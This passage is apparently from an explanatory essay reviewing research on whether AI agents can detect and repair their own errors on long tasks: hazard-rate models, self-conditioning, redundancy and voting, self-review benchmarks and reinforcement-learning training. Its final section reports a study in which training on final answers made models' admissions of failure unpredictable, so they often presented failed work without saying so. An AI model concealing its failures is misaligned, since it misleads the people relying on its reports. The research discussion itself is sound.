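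Ord also thought the fit suggested that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes. This inference seems weak. An agent that repairs 99% of its errors also has a constant hazard rate, though a much lower one, so the shape of the curve cannot distinguish it from an agent that makes fewer errors and repairs none. METR's researchers looked for recovery more directly by reading transcripts of failed runs. They found that models had become much better at adapting to mistakes instead of repeating failed actions. The agents still struggled where the environment gave no clear feedback.

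Human success rates fell more slowly with task length than a constant hazard would imply. People completed about half of the 1.5-hour tasks and more than 20% of the 12-hour tasks, whereas a constant hazard would predict about 6% at 12 hours. Perhaps people are better at going back to fix failed steps. Ord pointed out another possible explanation, that the data mixed people of different ability.

In February 2026 he gave up the constant hazard. A new analysis of METR's data had fitted a Weibull curve, a standard tool for studying how long things last:

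success = e^(−(t/λ)^k)

Here t is the length of the task, λ sets the length of task the agent can manage, and k describes how the risk of failure changes during the task. The half-life model is the case k = 1. If k is below 1, the risk declines as the task goes on. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, Ord reports k values of about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for humans. He also reports that the agents' k had barely changed over the years and that their progress had come from changes in λ.

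The difference matters a great deal when the required success rate is high. Take an agent with a 50% horizon of 12 hours. With a constant hazard, it would complete 6% of 48-hour tasks, and its 99% horizon would be about 10 minutes. With a Weibull curve and k = 0.6, it would complete 20% of the 48-hour tasks, but its 99% horizon would be less than 40 seconds. The type of curve METR uses fits the data about equally well and gives a 99% horizon about 20 times longer than the Weibull. Ord concluded that nobody really knows the 99% horizons, and that much useful work depends on them.

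A falling hazard may reflect a mixture of easy and hard tasks rather than self-correction. Suppose half of all tasks carry a constant risk of failure of 0.2% a minute and the other half 5%. Agents would complete 47% of one-hour tasks. By the half-life rule they should then complete 22% of two-hour tasks, but they would actually complete 39%, because nearly all the hard tasks fail in the first hour and the tasks still running are mostly easy ones. The risk appears to fall although it is constant within each task. Ord raised this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

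Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, proves in general that the usual kind of time-horizon curve cannot rule out a hazard that rises within each task, however well the curve is measured. Zhao instead looks at repeated runs of the same task. If the risk per minute is constant, completing a one-hour task twice is as hard as completing a similar two-hour task once, because both expose the agent to two hours of risk. In the example above, an agent would complete a one-hour task twice 39% of the time, which is also its success rate on two-hour tasks. If the risk rises during a task, the two-hour task is harder than two one-hour runs.

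The test found no model with a clearly falling hazard in METR's public records. In the older of two data releases, all five leading models showed a rising hazard, even when Zhao compared only runs launched at different times to guard against shared faults. The newer release is less clear. Three of the five leading models with enough runs launched at different times showed a rise, but none of the ten leading models did when Zhao used only tasks that METR had timed with real people rather than estimated.

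Zhao's preprint is recent and rests on assumptions that cannot be tested with its data. The main one is that a long task behaves like a short one that continues for longer. If longer tasks are instead harder per minute, the same results would appear even if the risk of failure stayed constant during the task. Distinguishing these explanations would require testing agents on the same task cut to several lengths. For now, the declining hazard is not good evidence that agents recover from their errors, and the gap between k for humans and k for agents is poor evidence that humans recover better. Chen and colleagues leave open whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks.

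### Mistakes that cause more mistakes

Sinha and colleagues avoided some of these difficulties by building a task in which every step is equally easy. They gave each model a dictionary pairing common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The model didn't need to plan or use outside knowledge, because the prompt supplied the plan and the necessary information.

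Most of the models got the first step right almost every time. But without step-by-step reasoning, even the best of the first group, the 32-billion-parameter version of Alibaba's Qwen3, had less than a 50% chance of reaching turn 15 without a mistake. Accuracy on individual turns also fell as the task went on, which contradicts the assumption that the risk of a mistake stays constant.

To find out why, the researchers altered the conversation history so that a chosen share of the model's earlier answers was wrong, then measured its accuracy at turn 100. The more errors the history contained, the more likely the model was to make another, an effect they call self-conditioning. This may happen because models are trained to predict text, and the most likely text after many wrong sums is another wrong sum. Making the models bigger did not prevent the effect. Those with more than 200 billion parameters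 were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but they still got worse when it did.

Self-conditioning makes it more valuable to repair mistakes quickly. Suppose that each uncorrected mistake raises the chance of a new one by b at every step, and that the agent has a chance c of repairing it at each step. The mistake then lasts 1/c steps on average and directly causes b/c others. If b is 5 percentage points and c is 20%, every 100 original mistakes grow to about 133. If b is greater than c, mistakes multiply faster than the agent can clear them. The repair also has to remove the bad example from the record the model works from. Sinha and colleagues found that models went longer before failing when they could see only the most recent turns, but this works only for tasks that don't depend on earlier turns.

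Reasoning models seem to avoid the problem, at least on this task. Qwen3 models with reasoning switched on were equally accurate at turn 100 whether their earlier answers were all wrong or all right. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have trained them to get the task right instead of continuing the pattern of earlier answers. Another possible reason is that they work out each turn without access to their earlier reasoning.

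The researchers also tested how many additions a model could complete in a single turn with at least 80% accuracy. GPT-5 completed 2,176, compared with 432 for Claude 4 Sonnet and 120 for Gemini 2.5 Pro. By the formula for H, GPT-5's result implies about one fatal error in 10,000 steps. Because that figure is a × u, GPT-5 may make very few slips or may regularly correct them during its reasoning, and the test doesn't show which.

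The researchers tested self-checking by telling the models at each turn to verify the previous total and recalculate it if necessary. Google's Gemma 3 models did better at first, but the extra text used up their context (the amount of text a model can take in at once) and their accuracy then collapsed. The reasoning models gained almost nothing and sometimes made arithmetic errors during the check.

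The exact numbers have limited value now because they come from 2025 models doing sums. Sinha and colleagues also looked for the same pattern in more realistic settings, using other researchers' notes on failed agent runs. They estimated that something like self-conditioning occurred in 20% of the failures on a benchmark for general assistants, 33% on one for online shopping, and 48% on one that takes place in simulated households. They acknowledge that judging which steps were correct on such tasks is subjective.

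### Reliable machines from unreliable parts

Engineers have built dependable machines from undependable components for decades, which is a good reason to think that a persistent error rate needn't limit the length of a task. The theory goes back to the mathematician John von Neumann, who published his 1952 lectures in 1956 as *Probabilistic Logics and the Synthesis of Reliable Organisms from Unreliable Components*. He treated error as "an essential part of the process" that designers should plan for from the start.

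The basic method is a majority vote. If three copies of a component each fail 1% of the time, independently, at least two fail together only 0.03% of the time. But the part that counts the votes is also unreliable, and if it fails 1% of the time, the final answer can be no more reliable than the counter. Von Neumann's solution, which he called multiplexing, was to carry every signal on a bundle of lines. A "restoring organ" repeatedly brings the lines back towards agreement, so scattered faults never build up into a wrong majority. Leverentz and Thomas (2018), in slides titled *Lectures on Probabilistic Logics*, summarise the result as showing that enough redundancy can drive the chance of error towards zero.

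A reliable system can be built from unreliable components only if those components are already fairly good. Warren McCulloch, a pioneer of mathematical models of the brain, recalled in *Reliable Systems Using Unreliable Units* that von Neumann was unhappy that his findings required better neurons than he could expect in a real brain. Gács (1986) adds that any information stored during a computation with unreliable components decays and needs active maintenance. An agent's notes and half-finished files have a similar weakness, since a mistake in them can go unnoticed until a later step relies on it.

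Logic gates are also easier to protect from errors than language models are. An engineer knows exactly what a gate should output, and gates usually fail independently of one another. Copies of the same language model share the same training, so they can all make the same mistake.

### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applied the idea to language models. It used the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which the player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. In earlier tests, leading reasoning models that had to produce the whole solution usually succeeded with five or six disks but failed every time with a few more.

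Meyerson and colleagues used GPT-4.1 mini, a small model without special training in reasoning, and asked it for only one move per call. Each call supplied a strategy for the whole puzzle, the current position of the disks and the previous move. The model replied with the next move and the new position, which the software passed to the next call. The software discarded any reply that was too long or badly formatted, since these were signs that the model had become confused. For each move, it collected replies until one answer had appeared three more times than any other.

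If p is the chance that a reply is right, and all the wrong replies agree with one another (the worst case), the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

where k is the required lead. With one wrong reply in 1,000 and k = 3, the vote fails about once in a billion moves, so the chance of any failure in the whole puzzle is roughly 0.1%. Without voting, the chance of finishing would be practically zero. The experiment worked as the theory predicted, and the system made every move correctly.

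Its success depended almost entirely on combining two methods, splitting the task and voting on the pieces, which only work together. If each call had to produce a long run of moves, few replies would be entirely correct, and the software would need far more replies before one answer won the vote. By the researchers' formula, with a 1% error rate per move, giving each call 1,000 moves would cost more than 10,000 times as much as giving it one. Splitting the task without voting would leave a million chances to fail.

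Sinha and colleagues got only marginal gains from voting with a small Gemma 3 model. Voting probably helped less because their model worked from a growing record of its own answers, which could bias its votes in the same way. Each call in the Hanoi experiment started fresh from a position that earlier votes had already checked. Some errors in that experiment were still correlated, and one move took 18 rounds of voting to settle. The researchers found that discarding suspicious replies helped mainly by reducing the number of moves on which several replies were wrong.

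The puzzle suits this method unusually well. A short program can solve it, the researchers supplied the strategy, and the position of the disks gives the next call all the information it needs. Replies are also easy to compare because each move has one right answer. The system never checks earlier moves for mistakes, so the result shows that redundancy can replace self-correction when someone can divide the work into small, checkable pieces, but not that a model can find its own errors.

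Forecasting revenue from a workbook is much harder to split up this way, because the meaning of one column may depend on several other sheets. Voting can also make the forecast worse. If 60% of replies mistake the running total for monthly revenue, a vote that requires a lead of three picks the correct reading only 23% of the time, and one that requires a lead of ten picks it less than 2% of the time.

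## Can today's models find and repair their own mistakes?

The best current models can nearly always repair a mistake in a simple text once a program identifies exactly what is wrong. Models are much less dependable when they have to find the mistake themselves, though most experiments on this used models that are now one to three years old. Some of these experiments measure detection, location and repair separately, which is useful because a model can be good at one and poor at another.

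### The early results

Huang, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, asked four models to answer questions, criticise their own answers and then answer again. They tested GPT-3.5 on a full set of 1,319 school mathematics problems and the other models on a sample of 200. Accuracy fell for all four models.

| Model | First answer | After one review | After two reviews |
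|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% |
| GPT-4 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | 91.5% | 88.0% | 90.0% |
| Llama 2 (70B) | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% |

When GPT-3.5 reviewed its answers to multiple-choice common-sense questions once, its accuracy fell from 75.8% to 38.1%. The wrong options in this test often look relevant, and being asked to reconsider seems to have pushed the model towards one of them. In mathematics, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer about three-quarters of the time, but when it changed an answer, it more often introduced an error than corrected one.

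Earlier papers had reported large gains on the same tests. Huang and colleagues could reproduce those gains only by copying a flaw in the earlier method. After each attempt, a program compared the model's answer with the answer key and stopped the revision as soon as the answer was right. The model therefore never had a chance to replace a right answer with a wrong one, so extra attempts could not lower its score. With this procedure, GPT-3.5's score on the common-sense questions rose from 75.8% to 89.7%.

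A model that couldn't recognize its mistakes would also have improved. Each question has five options. If the model picked at random from the untried options each time the program rejected an answer, two rounds would raise its accuracy from 75.8% to about 88%. Most of the apparent self-correction could therefore have come from eliminating wrong options. The program also needs the answer key to reject answers, and anyone who has the key doesn't need the model to correct itself.

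Some of the other gains came from weak first prompts. On a constrained writing task, one earlier method raised a model's score from 44 to 67, partly because the revision prompt had better instructions than the first prompt. When Huang and colleagues put the better instructions in the first prompt, the first answer scored 81.8 and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1.

Kamoi, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *When Can LLMs Actually Correct Their Own Mistakes?*, found similar problems across the literature up to May 2024. They argued that a fair test must start from the best first answer the model can give with the same information it will have during the review. A test that lets the model search the web only during the review is unfair, because the model could have searched before answering. The model may still run its code before revising it, because it has to write the code first.

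By this standard, Kamoi and colleagues found no reliable evidence that models could correct themselves on general tasks through prompting alone. The exceptions were tasks unusually well suited to checking, such as those whose answers split into separate parts. Correction worked well with reliable outside feedback, and large-scale training for it also helped. They concluded that the bottleneck was producing good feedback, which casts doubt on the common assumption that recognising an error is easier than avoiding one.

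### Detecting the error

A model may miss an error because it lacks the necessary knowledge, or because it doesn't use the knowledge it has. Tsui (2025), in *Self-Correction Bench*, separated the two by showing models the same mistake in two places. In one version the user asks what 1 + 1 is and suggests 3. In the other, the user only asks the question, and the words "The answer is 3" already stand at the start of the model's own reply. The model then continues from there. Tsui defined the self-correction blind spot as

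blind spot = 1 − (accuracy when the error is in the model's reply) / (accuracy when the error is in the user's message)

Across 14 open models without reasoning training, the blind spot averaged 64.5%, meaning they recovered from an error in their own reply about a third as often as from the same error in the user's message. The tests used 286 trivial questions, 1,313 school mathematics solutions with planted errors, and 448 solutions with errors that language models had made. The blind spot was 52.5% for Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku and 41.4% for its Claude Sonnet 4.

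Adding the word "Wait" after the mistake shrank the blind spot by 89.3% on average. With its reasoning mode off, Qwen3-32B recovered from 4.5% of the errors without "Wait" and 79.3% with it. Tsui attributes the problem largely to training data. Ordinary training examples are polished answers that typically contain no words such as "wait" or "hold on", while examples written by reasoning models typically contain dozens. Reasoning models had little or no blind spot, and some did slightly better with errors in their own replies. The deeper mechanism is less clear, and *Spectral Origins of the Self-Correction Blind Spot in Autoregressive Generation* (2026) points out that the practical remedies don't explain why producing a text should make a model worse at seeing its errors.

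The blind spot is probably a minor problem for today's leading models, which nearly all reason before they answer. Removing it might not have helped even the older ones much. Most of Tsui's figures come from planted errors. When he showed models their own uncorrected mistakes as someone else's work, they caught only 4.3% to 10.8%. If an agent began catching 10.8% of the errors that now ruin its long tasks, its hazard rate would fall by the same share and its time horizon would grow by about 12%, far too little to break the trend. A model had the knowledge to catch at least 10.8% of these errors, but it may be unable to catch the rest.

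Every item in the main tests contained an error, so the scores also don't measure how often "Wait" would make a model abandon a right answer. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) has the same gap, which makes its detection rates hard to interpret. Li gave three models 500 of the harder school mathematics problems each, then asked each model whether the solutions it had got wrong were correct. GPT-3.5 recognised 82% of its 168 errors, DeepSeek-Chat 57% of its 30, and Claude 3 Haiku 10% of its 148. But a model that called every solution incorrect would have scored 100%. GPT-3.5 may have been good at detecting errors or just inclined to call solutions incorrect, and its results in Huang and colleagues' tests make the second explanation quite plausible.

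### Locating it

After detecting a wrong answer, a model still has to find the step that caused the error. *LLMs cannot find reasoning errors, but can correct them* (2024) reported that models were bad at this but could often correct the error when told where it was. A small classifier trained on mistakes from other subjects was better at finding the faulty steps than a prompted large model.

In *Structure Enables Effective Self-Localization of Errors in LLMs*, Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026) think the difficulty lies partly in the format. Models usually write their reasoning as continuous text, which makes it hard to tell where one step ends and the next begins. In the researchers' method, the model writes one complete step at a time, and the software numbers the steps. If a check finds the final answer wrong, the model names the first faulty step. The software deletes that step and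 everything after it, and the model continues from there.

Samanta and colleagues tested their numbered-step method on eight open models with 3 billion to 120 billion parameters and on six reasoning benchmarks, mostly using 100 problems from each. When an answer key identified the wrong answers, the method brought gains of 20–40%. Using an answer key reintroduces the flaw that Huang and colleagues identified, so some of this gain may be luck on a second attempt. But with the same procedure and answer key, numbered steps still did better than ordinary unnumbered reasoning, particularly in the larger models, which located their errors more accurately. When the models had to judge their own answers, the method still produced a net gain, while existing self-correction methods could break more answers than they fixed.

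Numbered steps would help an agent that misreads a revenue column only if one of the steps states how it interpreted the column. If the agent just starts adding the entries as monthly figures, no step contains the mistaken assumption. The agent can still go back to the addition, but the addition is correct.

A wrong hint about where an error is can make a model less likely to fix it than no hint at all. Li asked each of three models to locate its error, then included that location as a hint in the request for a correction. GPT-3.5's repair rate fell from 26.8% to 15.5%, and Claude 3 Haiku's fell from 29.1% to 12.8%. Li writes that the hints hurt all three models, but DeepSeek-Chat repaired eight of its 30 errors with them and five without. Wrong locations are the most likely explanation for the two declines, but Li didn't measure the hints' accuracy.

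### Do stronger models make deeper errors?

Li's main claim is that, without hints, the most accurate of the three models repaired the smallest share of its errors. DeepSeek-Chat solved 94% of the problems but repaired only 17% of its errors. GPT-3.5 solved 66% and repaired 27%, and Claude 3 Haiku solved 70% and repaired 29%. Li explains this with an "error depth" hypothesis, which holds that stronger models make fewer mistakes, but deeper ones that are harder to fix. Arithmetic slips made up 62% of GPT-3.5's errors and 22% of DeepSeek-Chat's, whose other errors were mostly faulty logic or misunderstandings of the problem.

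If the hypothesis is right, the forecasters' scenario becomes less likely, because general improvement would leave models with errors that they are less and less able to repair. But the evidence for it is thin. DeepSeek-Chat repaired five of 30 errors (17%), and three more repairs would have brought it level with GPT-3.5. The 95% confidence interval runs from 6% to 35%, which includes the rates of both other models. Claude 3 Haiku also doesn't fit the hypothesis. By Li's count, 63% of its errors were deep, compared with 38% of GPT-3.5's, yet it repaired slightly more of them. The models also classified their own errors, which they may do badly. All three models are old, so the study doesn't show how well a 2026 reasoning model repairs its mistakes.

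A similar pattern would appear if stronger models were better at correcting themselves before they answered. Suppose two models each make 100 mistakes while working, 80 that are easy to fix and 20 that they can't fix. The first model fixes 75 of the easy mistakes as it reasons and the other five in a later review. The second fixes all 80 in the review. Both models repair 80 mistakes, but the repair rate measured in the review alone would be 20% for the first (5 of the remaining 25) and 80% for the second (80 of 100). A low repair rate after the answer is therefore weak evidence that a reasoning model is bad at self-correction.

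Li also allowed up to three rounds of checking and solving again. GPT-3.5 then reached the right answer on 68% of the problems it had got wrong, Claude 3 Haiku on 61% and DeepSeek-Chat on 20%. These figures overstate the models' ability to correct themselves, because every problem in the experiment had a wrong first answer, leaving no correct first answers that the extra rounds could make wrong.

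### Self-review in newer models

*When Does Intrinsic Self-Correction Help?* (Stav, Berlowitz and colleagues, 2026) reports a better test on five newer models. Each model reviewed all its answers, right and wrong, without an answer key or other outside help. Averaged over the models, the reviews improved results on every benchmark, a clear change from 2023.

The size of the improvement depended on how easy an answer was to check. The easiest answers to check were in Boolean satisfiability (SAT), where the model must find true or false values for variables that make a logical formula true. Finding the values is hard, but checking them only requires going through the formula. The researchers also used BIG-Bench Extra Hard (BBEH), a set of difficult reasoning problems, and multiple-choice questions from Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), which tests expert knowledge. The shares in this table are calculated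 from the researchers' counts of answers that changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right.

| Task and model | Wrong answers fixed | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAT, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 100% | 0% | 97.0% → 100% |
| SAT, DeepSeek V3.1 | 68% | 0.5% | 78.6% → 92.7% |
| BBEH open-ended, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 9% | 0.5% | 80.9% → 82.3% |
| BBEH open-ended, DeepSeek V3.1 | 22% | 7% | 35.3% → 47.0% |
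| BBEH multiple choice, Gemini 3 Pro Preview | 25% | 3% | 84.0% → 85.1% |
| BBEH multiple choice, DeepSeek V3.1 | 11% | 8% | 39.0% → 42.8% |
| HLE, Gemini 2.5 Pro | 16% | 27% | 34.2% → 35.4% |
| HLE, DeepSeek V3.1 | 17% | 63% | 13.5% → 20.0% |

A model can score better after reviewing its answers even if it judges them poorly. On HLE, DeepSeek V3.1's review turned nearly two-thirds of its right answers wrong, but accuracy rose because so few answers were right to begin with. The same kind of review would do a lot of damage to work that was mostly sound.

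Gemini 3 Pro Preview hardly ever spoiled a right answer on the open-ended problems, but it fixed only 9% of the wrong ones. As a rough illustration, suppose an agent makes a mistake in 1% of its steps and reviews every step with those success rates. The review adds false alarms at 0.5% a step and repairs 9% of all errors, so the hazard rate becomes 1.5% × 0.91, or about 1.4%, compared with 1% if the agent skips the reviews. Steps in a long task may well be easier to check than hard reasoning problems, but the example shows that a small gain in test accuracy need not bring a longer time horizon.

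The newer results give the error-depth hypothesis mixed support. On the open-ended BBEH problems, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed a smaller share of its errors than the other four models, which fixed 14–24%, as the hypothesis predicts. But it fixed the second-largest share on the multiple-choice problems from the same collection, and all of its errors on SAT. Whether an error can be checked seems to matter at least as much as the strength of the model that made it. Within BBEH, review also helped more on the types of problem rated more checkable (a correlation of 0.65), though the ratings came from two other language models.

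Stav and colleagues also found that Claude Haiku 4.5 revised compulsively in Codenames, a word game in which one player gives a clue meant to lead a partner to certain words. The model replaced its first clue in about 99% of turns, and its score fell by a tenth. It didn't do this on the other tasks.

Part of the gain in this study could come simply from the extra computation the model gets in a second pass. The researchers didn't compare the reviews with other uses of the same computation, such as taking several answers and voting.

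### Restating the problem

Reviewing an answer line by line is unlikely to reveal that the whole approach rests on a misunderstanding. In *Beyond Output Critique*, Rahmani, Wan and colleagues (2026) therefore tried a method they call task distillation. After its first answer, the model writes a structured summary of the problem, listing the given quantities, the constraints and the general type of task. It then solves the problem again using the summary, the original question and its first answer.

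They tested it on two sets of problems from AIME (a mathematics competition), an arithmetic puzzle called Game of 24, alphabetical sorting and chess positions with a mate in one. The table compares its average accuracy over the five tasks after one round with that of Self-Refine, an established method in which the model criticises and rewrites its answer.

| Model | First answer | Self-Refine | Task distillation |
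|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 30% | 25% | 54% |
| GPT-4o | 34% | 36% | 51% |
| o3-mini | 73% | 70% | 78% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 69% | 61% | 72% |

This is a real positive result, because the models had no answer key and Self-Refine lowered accuracy in three of the four. GPT-4o mini's accuracy on Game of 24 rose from 39% to 88%. It changed wrong answers to right ones on 51% of all the puzzles and right answers to wrong ones on 2%.

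The gains were much smaller in the two reasoning models. On Game of 24, DeepSeek-R1 fixed 12% and spoiled 11%, for almost no net gain. Reasoning models probably already do much of this restating before they answer, which would leave less for the method to add. Some of the other changes are based on very few problems. Rahmani and colleagues report a 200% improvement for GPT-4o mini on the 2025 AIME problems, which is a rise from two correct answers out of 30 to six.

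The method also may not count as self-correction, because the model never has to detect or locate an error. It solves every problem again with better preparation. By Kamoi and colleagues' standard, the fair comparison would be a model that writes the summary before its first answer. The label may not matter in practice. An agent that had to explain each column in a workbook might well notice that one holds a running total, although it could also copy its misreading into the summary.

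Small models benefited when a larger model wrote the summaries, though this is outside help rather than self-correction. Accuracy rose from its starting level by an average of 155% for Qwen 2.5 7B and 121% for Llama 3.3 70B.

### Tests, tools and second models

Outside feedback can identify a model's mistakes, but the model must still repair them. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 19 models could do so when the feedback was always complete and correct. The models wrote short texts under strict rules, such as an exact word count, certain words in certain positions, or a fixed number of sentences without particular words. A program checked each draft and reported every remaining violation, for instance that the text was seven words short. The models could revise each text up to eight times, and the test included 480 cases for each of the three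 kinds of rule.

GPT-5.6 Sol satisfied all the rules in 99.8% of cases and Claude Opus 5 in 99.0%. Gemini 3.6 Flash reached 92.8%, DeepSeek V4 Flash 74.0% and Qwen3 1.7B, the smallest model, 17.4%. Size and age don't fully explain the differences, since Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from 2024, scored 75.8%, while the much larger Qwen3 32B scored 56.0%.

The weaker models failed because they revised poorly as well as because they began with worse drafts. When Llama 3.1 8B and GLM-4 9B revised the same GLM-written drafts to an exact length, Llama succeeded 85.4% of the time and GLM 8.3%. Some models seemed barely able to turn a correct instruction into a correct edit. Qwen3 30B-A3B typically left the word count unchanged for requests ranging from cutting 10 words to adding 20.

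Between 79% and 90% of failed runs, depending on the kind of rule, repeated an earlier draft exactly. Jiang and colleagues tried deleting the record of earlier attempts while keeping the current draft and its feedback. In the length tasks, this made Llama 3.1 8B 42 percentage points more likely to escape the repetition on its next attempt, but raised its final success rate by only 11 points, to 22%. Deleting the record therefore helps with the tendency of earlier errors to cause new ones, but it doesn't teach the model how to make the right edit.

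The near-perfect scores come from very favourable conditions. The program, rather than the model, detected and located each violation, and in the length tasks it also gave the size of the repair. Tests in ordinary software work give an agent less information, because a failed test shows that something is wrong but often not which line caused it or whether the test itself is at fault. Many tasks, including forecasting next year's revenue, have no such test.

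A second model can act as a reviewer where no test exists, but it needs to make different mistakes from the first. Huang and colleagues had three copies of GPT-3.5 debate their answers to the school mathematics problems. After two rounds, which used nine responses, accuracy was 83.0%, compared with 88.2% for a majority vote among nine independent responses. Tsui suggests that passing work to another agent could avoid the blind spot, because the second agent would treat the error as someone else's. That may help with older models, but his figure of 4.3–10.8% for natural errors gives little reason to expect much of a reviewer with the same knowledge as the author. The small error-finding classifier suggests that a reviewer with different training has a better chance.

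Only the result on exact feedback covers models near the frontier of late 2026. The strongest model tested on self-review without help is Gemini 3 Pro Preview, which Google has since superseded, and its large gains came only where answers were easy to check. Huang and colleagues found steep losses in models from 2023, but Stav and colleagues' results suggest that newer models no longer show them. Researchers have shown the large blind spot only in models working without reasoning, and error depth remains a hypothesis based mainly on three old models. None of these experiments measures whether a leading model can find its own mistake hours into a job without a test to alert it. OpenAI's agents still failed more than half of their two-to-four-hour research tasks in October, so many errors survive, but success rates don't show whether the agents missed the errors, looked in the wrong place or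 made the wrong repair.

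## What would scaling have to deliver to make self-correction reliable?

Reliable self-correction depends on at least six conditions. AI systems now meet most of them in mathematics, where a program can check every step of a proof, but few in ordinary office work. Optimists and sceptics about scaling disagree mainly about whether more compute will extend the skill from mathematics to office work.

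### Six conditions

The verifier, which is often the model itself, has to be better at judging work than the model is at producing it. This gets harder as the model improves. In tests by Stav and colleagues, Gemini 3 Pro Preview fixed wrong answers to open-ended problems at about 18 times the rate at which it spoiled right ones. Its starting accuracy was 81%, where a ratio of about 4 is enough for self-correction to help. A ratio of 18 would stop helping once the model was right about 95% of the time.

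A check is much less useful if it fails in the same places as the original work. Suppose two reviewers read the same work and each misses 10% of the errors. If their misses are independent, 1% of errors get past both. If the second misses half of what the first missed, 5% do. Two copies of one language model don't protect against shared errors the way separately written versions of proof-checking software do. Hindustan Times' *Why mathematicians must rely on machines to check new results* explains that these versions are written in several programming languages, and a bug in one is unlikely to be present in another.

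Errors also have to come to light early, while the agent can still undo them. If an agent makes mistakes at a rate of a per step, discovers each one d steps later and then redoes everything since, a job of n steps takes roughly

total steps = n × (1 + a × d)

If an agent makes one mistake per 100 steps and notices each one 10 steps later, redoing the work makes the job take 10% longer. If it notices each one 1,000 steps later, the job takes 11 times as long. Some actions, such as sending an email, can't be undone. People can reduce these problems a good deal without better models by having agents work on copies and save their progress often.

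When an agent can't repair a mistake, it needs to stop or ask for help. This makes it more useful even if it doesn't complete more tasks, because people then know which results to check.

These skills must also carry over to tasks without automatic checks. Reinforcement learning works most easily where a program can check the answer, but much paid work can't be checked that way.

Finally, the checking has to cost less than the human work it replaces. OpenAI's median researcher already used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026. A method that made those agents reliable by using 30 times the compute would raise that to $72,000 a day at the same prices.

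### Rewarding right answers

Polished training examples contain no mistakes for a model to recover from. In reinforcement learning, the model makes its own mistakes and is rewarded if it still reaches the right answer.

SCoRe, a method Google DeepMind published in 2024, applied this to an explicit second attempt. The model answered a question, reviewed its answer without any hint, and answered again. If training rewards only the second answer, the model can give its best answer first and then repeat it. To prevent this, the researchers first trained the second answer while keeping the first close to the model's original behaviour. They then trained both, with a bonus for turning a wrong answer into a right one and a penalty for the reverse.

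Before this training, Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash became less accurate when it reviewed its answers to competition mathematics problems, falling from 52.6% to 41.4%. After the training, reviewing raised its accuracy from 60.0% to 64.4%. The model mostly learned to leave correct answers unchanged. The researchers' counts imply that the share of right answers it spoiled fell from 30% to 2%, while the share of wrong answers it fixed rose only from about 10% to 15%.

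DeepSeek-R1 (2025), from the Chinese company DeepSeek, did not use the separate second attempt. Training rewarded an early version, R1-Zero, only for a correct final answer in the required format. The model made several attempts at each question, and training then made the text of above-average attempts more likely and that of below-average attempts less likely.

Suppose a model makes 16 attempts at a problem and four succeed. The average reward is 0.25, so each success counts +0.75 and each failure −0.25 (leaving out a rescaling step). If three of the successes and two of the failures include a passage in which the model rechecks its work, rechecking gets a net score of 3 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 1.75 and becomes more common, without anyone having to label individual steps. R1-Zero's accuracy on the 2024 AIME rose from 15.6% to more than 70%. Its reasoning also grew much longer and began to include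 "wait" followed by a return to earlier steps.

By the same arithmetic, the model learns nothing if all 16 attempts fail, because every score equals the average. If no attempt contains a useful check, training has no useful check to reinforce. A pointless check in a successful attempt also gets as much credit as one that caught an error. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (2025), Liu, Chen and colleagues found that DeepSeek's base model already wrote such "wait" passages before any reinforcement learning, so the training probably did more to strengthen this behavior than to create it.

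### Planted errors

Reinforcement learning takes a lot of compute because the model has to attempt every question many times. Planting errors in worked solutions and training the model to correct them takes less. Engineers have trained self-driving systems in a similar way, shifting the camera off-centre so that the system learns to steer back. *Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models* (Wu, Kapur and colleagues, 2025) tested the method on three small models with four-digit multiplication and 4 × 4 Sudoku. A fifth of the training solutions contained one to four planted errors, each followed by a statement that the step was wrong and then the correct step.

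The models learned to recognise planted errors but mostly failed on natural ones, which the researchers collected from the same base models after ordinary training.

| Model and task | Planted errors recognised | Natural errors recognised |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5, Sudoku | 94% | 8% |
| Gemma 3, multiplication | 83% | 20% |
| Qwen2.5, multiplication | 100% | 78% |

Even in the last case, the share of errors that Qwen2.5 corrected fell from 99% to 40%. The models often flagged a mistake and then repeated the same wrong step.

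The researchers checked whether the result arose because they had planted the wrong kinds of error. For each of 100 natural errors in multiplication, they generated 10,000 planted ones, and for every model at least 95% of the natural errors matched a planted one exactly. Wu and colleagues think context matters instead, because a model goes wrong at particular points in particular problems. That seems plausible, since a model that would have got a step right probably gives a randomly planted slip a low probability, whereas its own slips come where it already gives the wrong digit a high one.

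The models had 1 to 1.5 billion parameters and worked on toy problems, and the scoring ignored false alarms. But SCoRe's developers also found that a model can learn to correct one set of errors and still do badly at correcting its own. The result is a reason to distrust tests built on planted errors, including most of Tsui's.

### Admitting failure

Training that rewards only final answers never rewards a model for reporting that it failed. An accurate report of failure appears only in failed attempts, so it would always score −0.25 in the 16-attempt example.

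Feng, Goodman and colleagues (2026), in *When Do Models Admit They Are Wrong?*, studied how training affects whether a model admits its failures. They took a small Qwen model that already reported many of its failures and trained it on Countdown, a puzzle in which the player combines four numbers to reach a target. They rewarded only correct solutions and repeated the training 20 times with different random seeds. The resulting models solved between 34% and 49% of the puzzles and admitted between 26% and 90% of their failures.

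Even with the seed fixed, admission rates still ranged from 19% to 85% when the researchers changed only how the computer grouped its calculations, which affects only rounding. The 20 models averaged 63%, compared with 68% before training, so the training mainly made admissions unpredictable.

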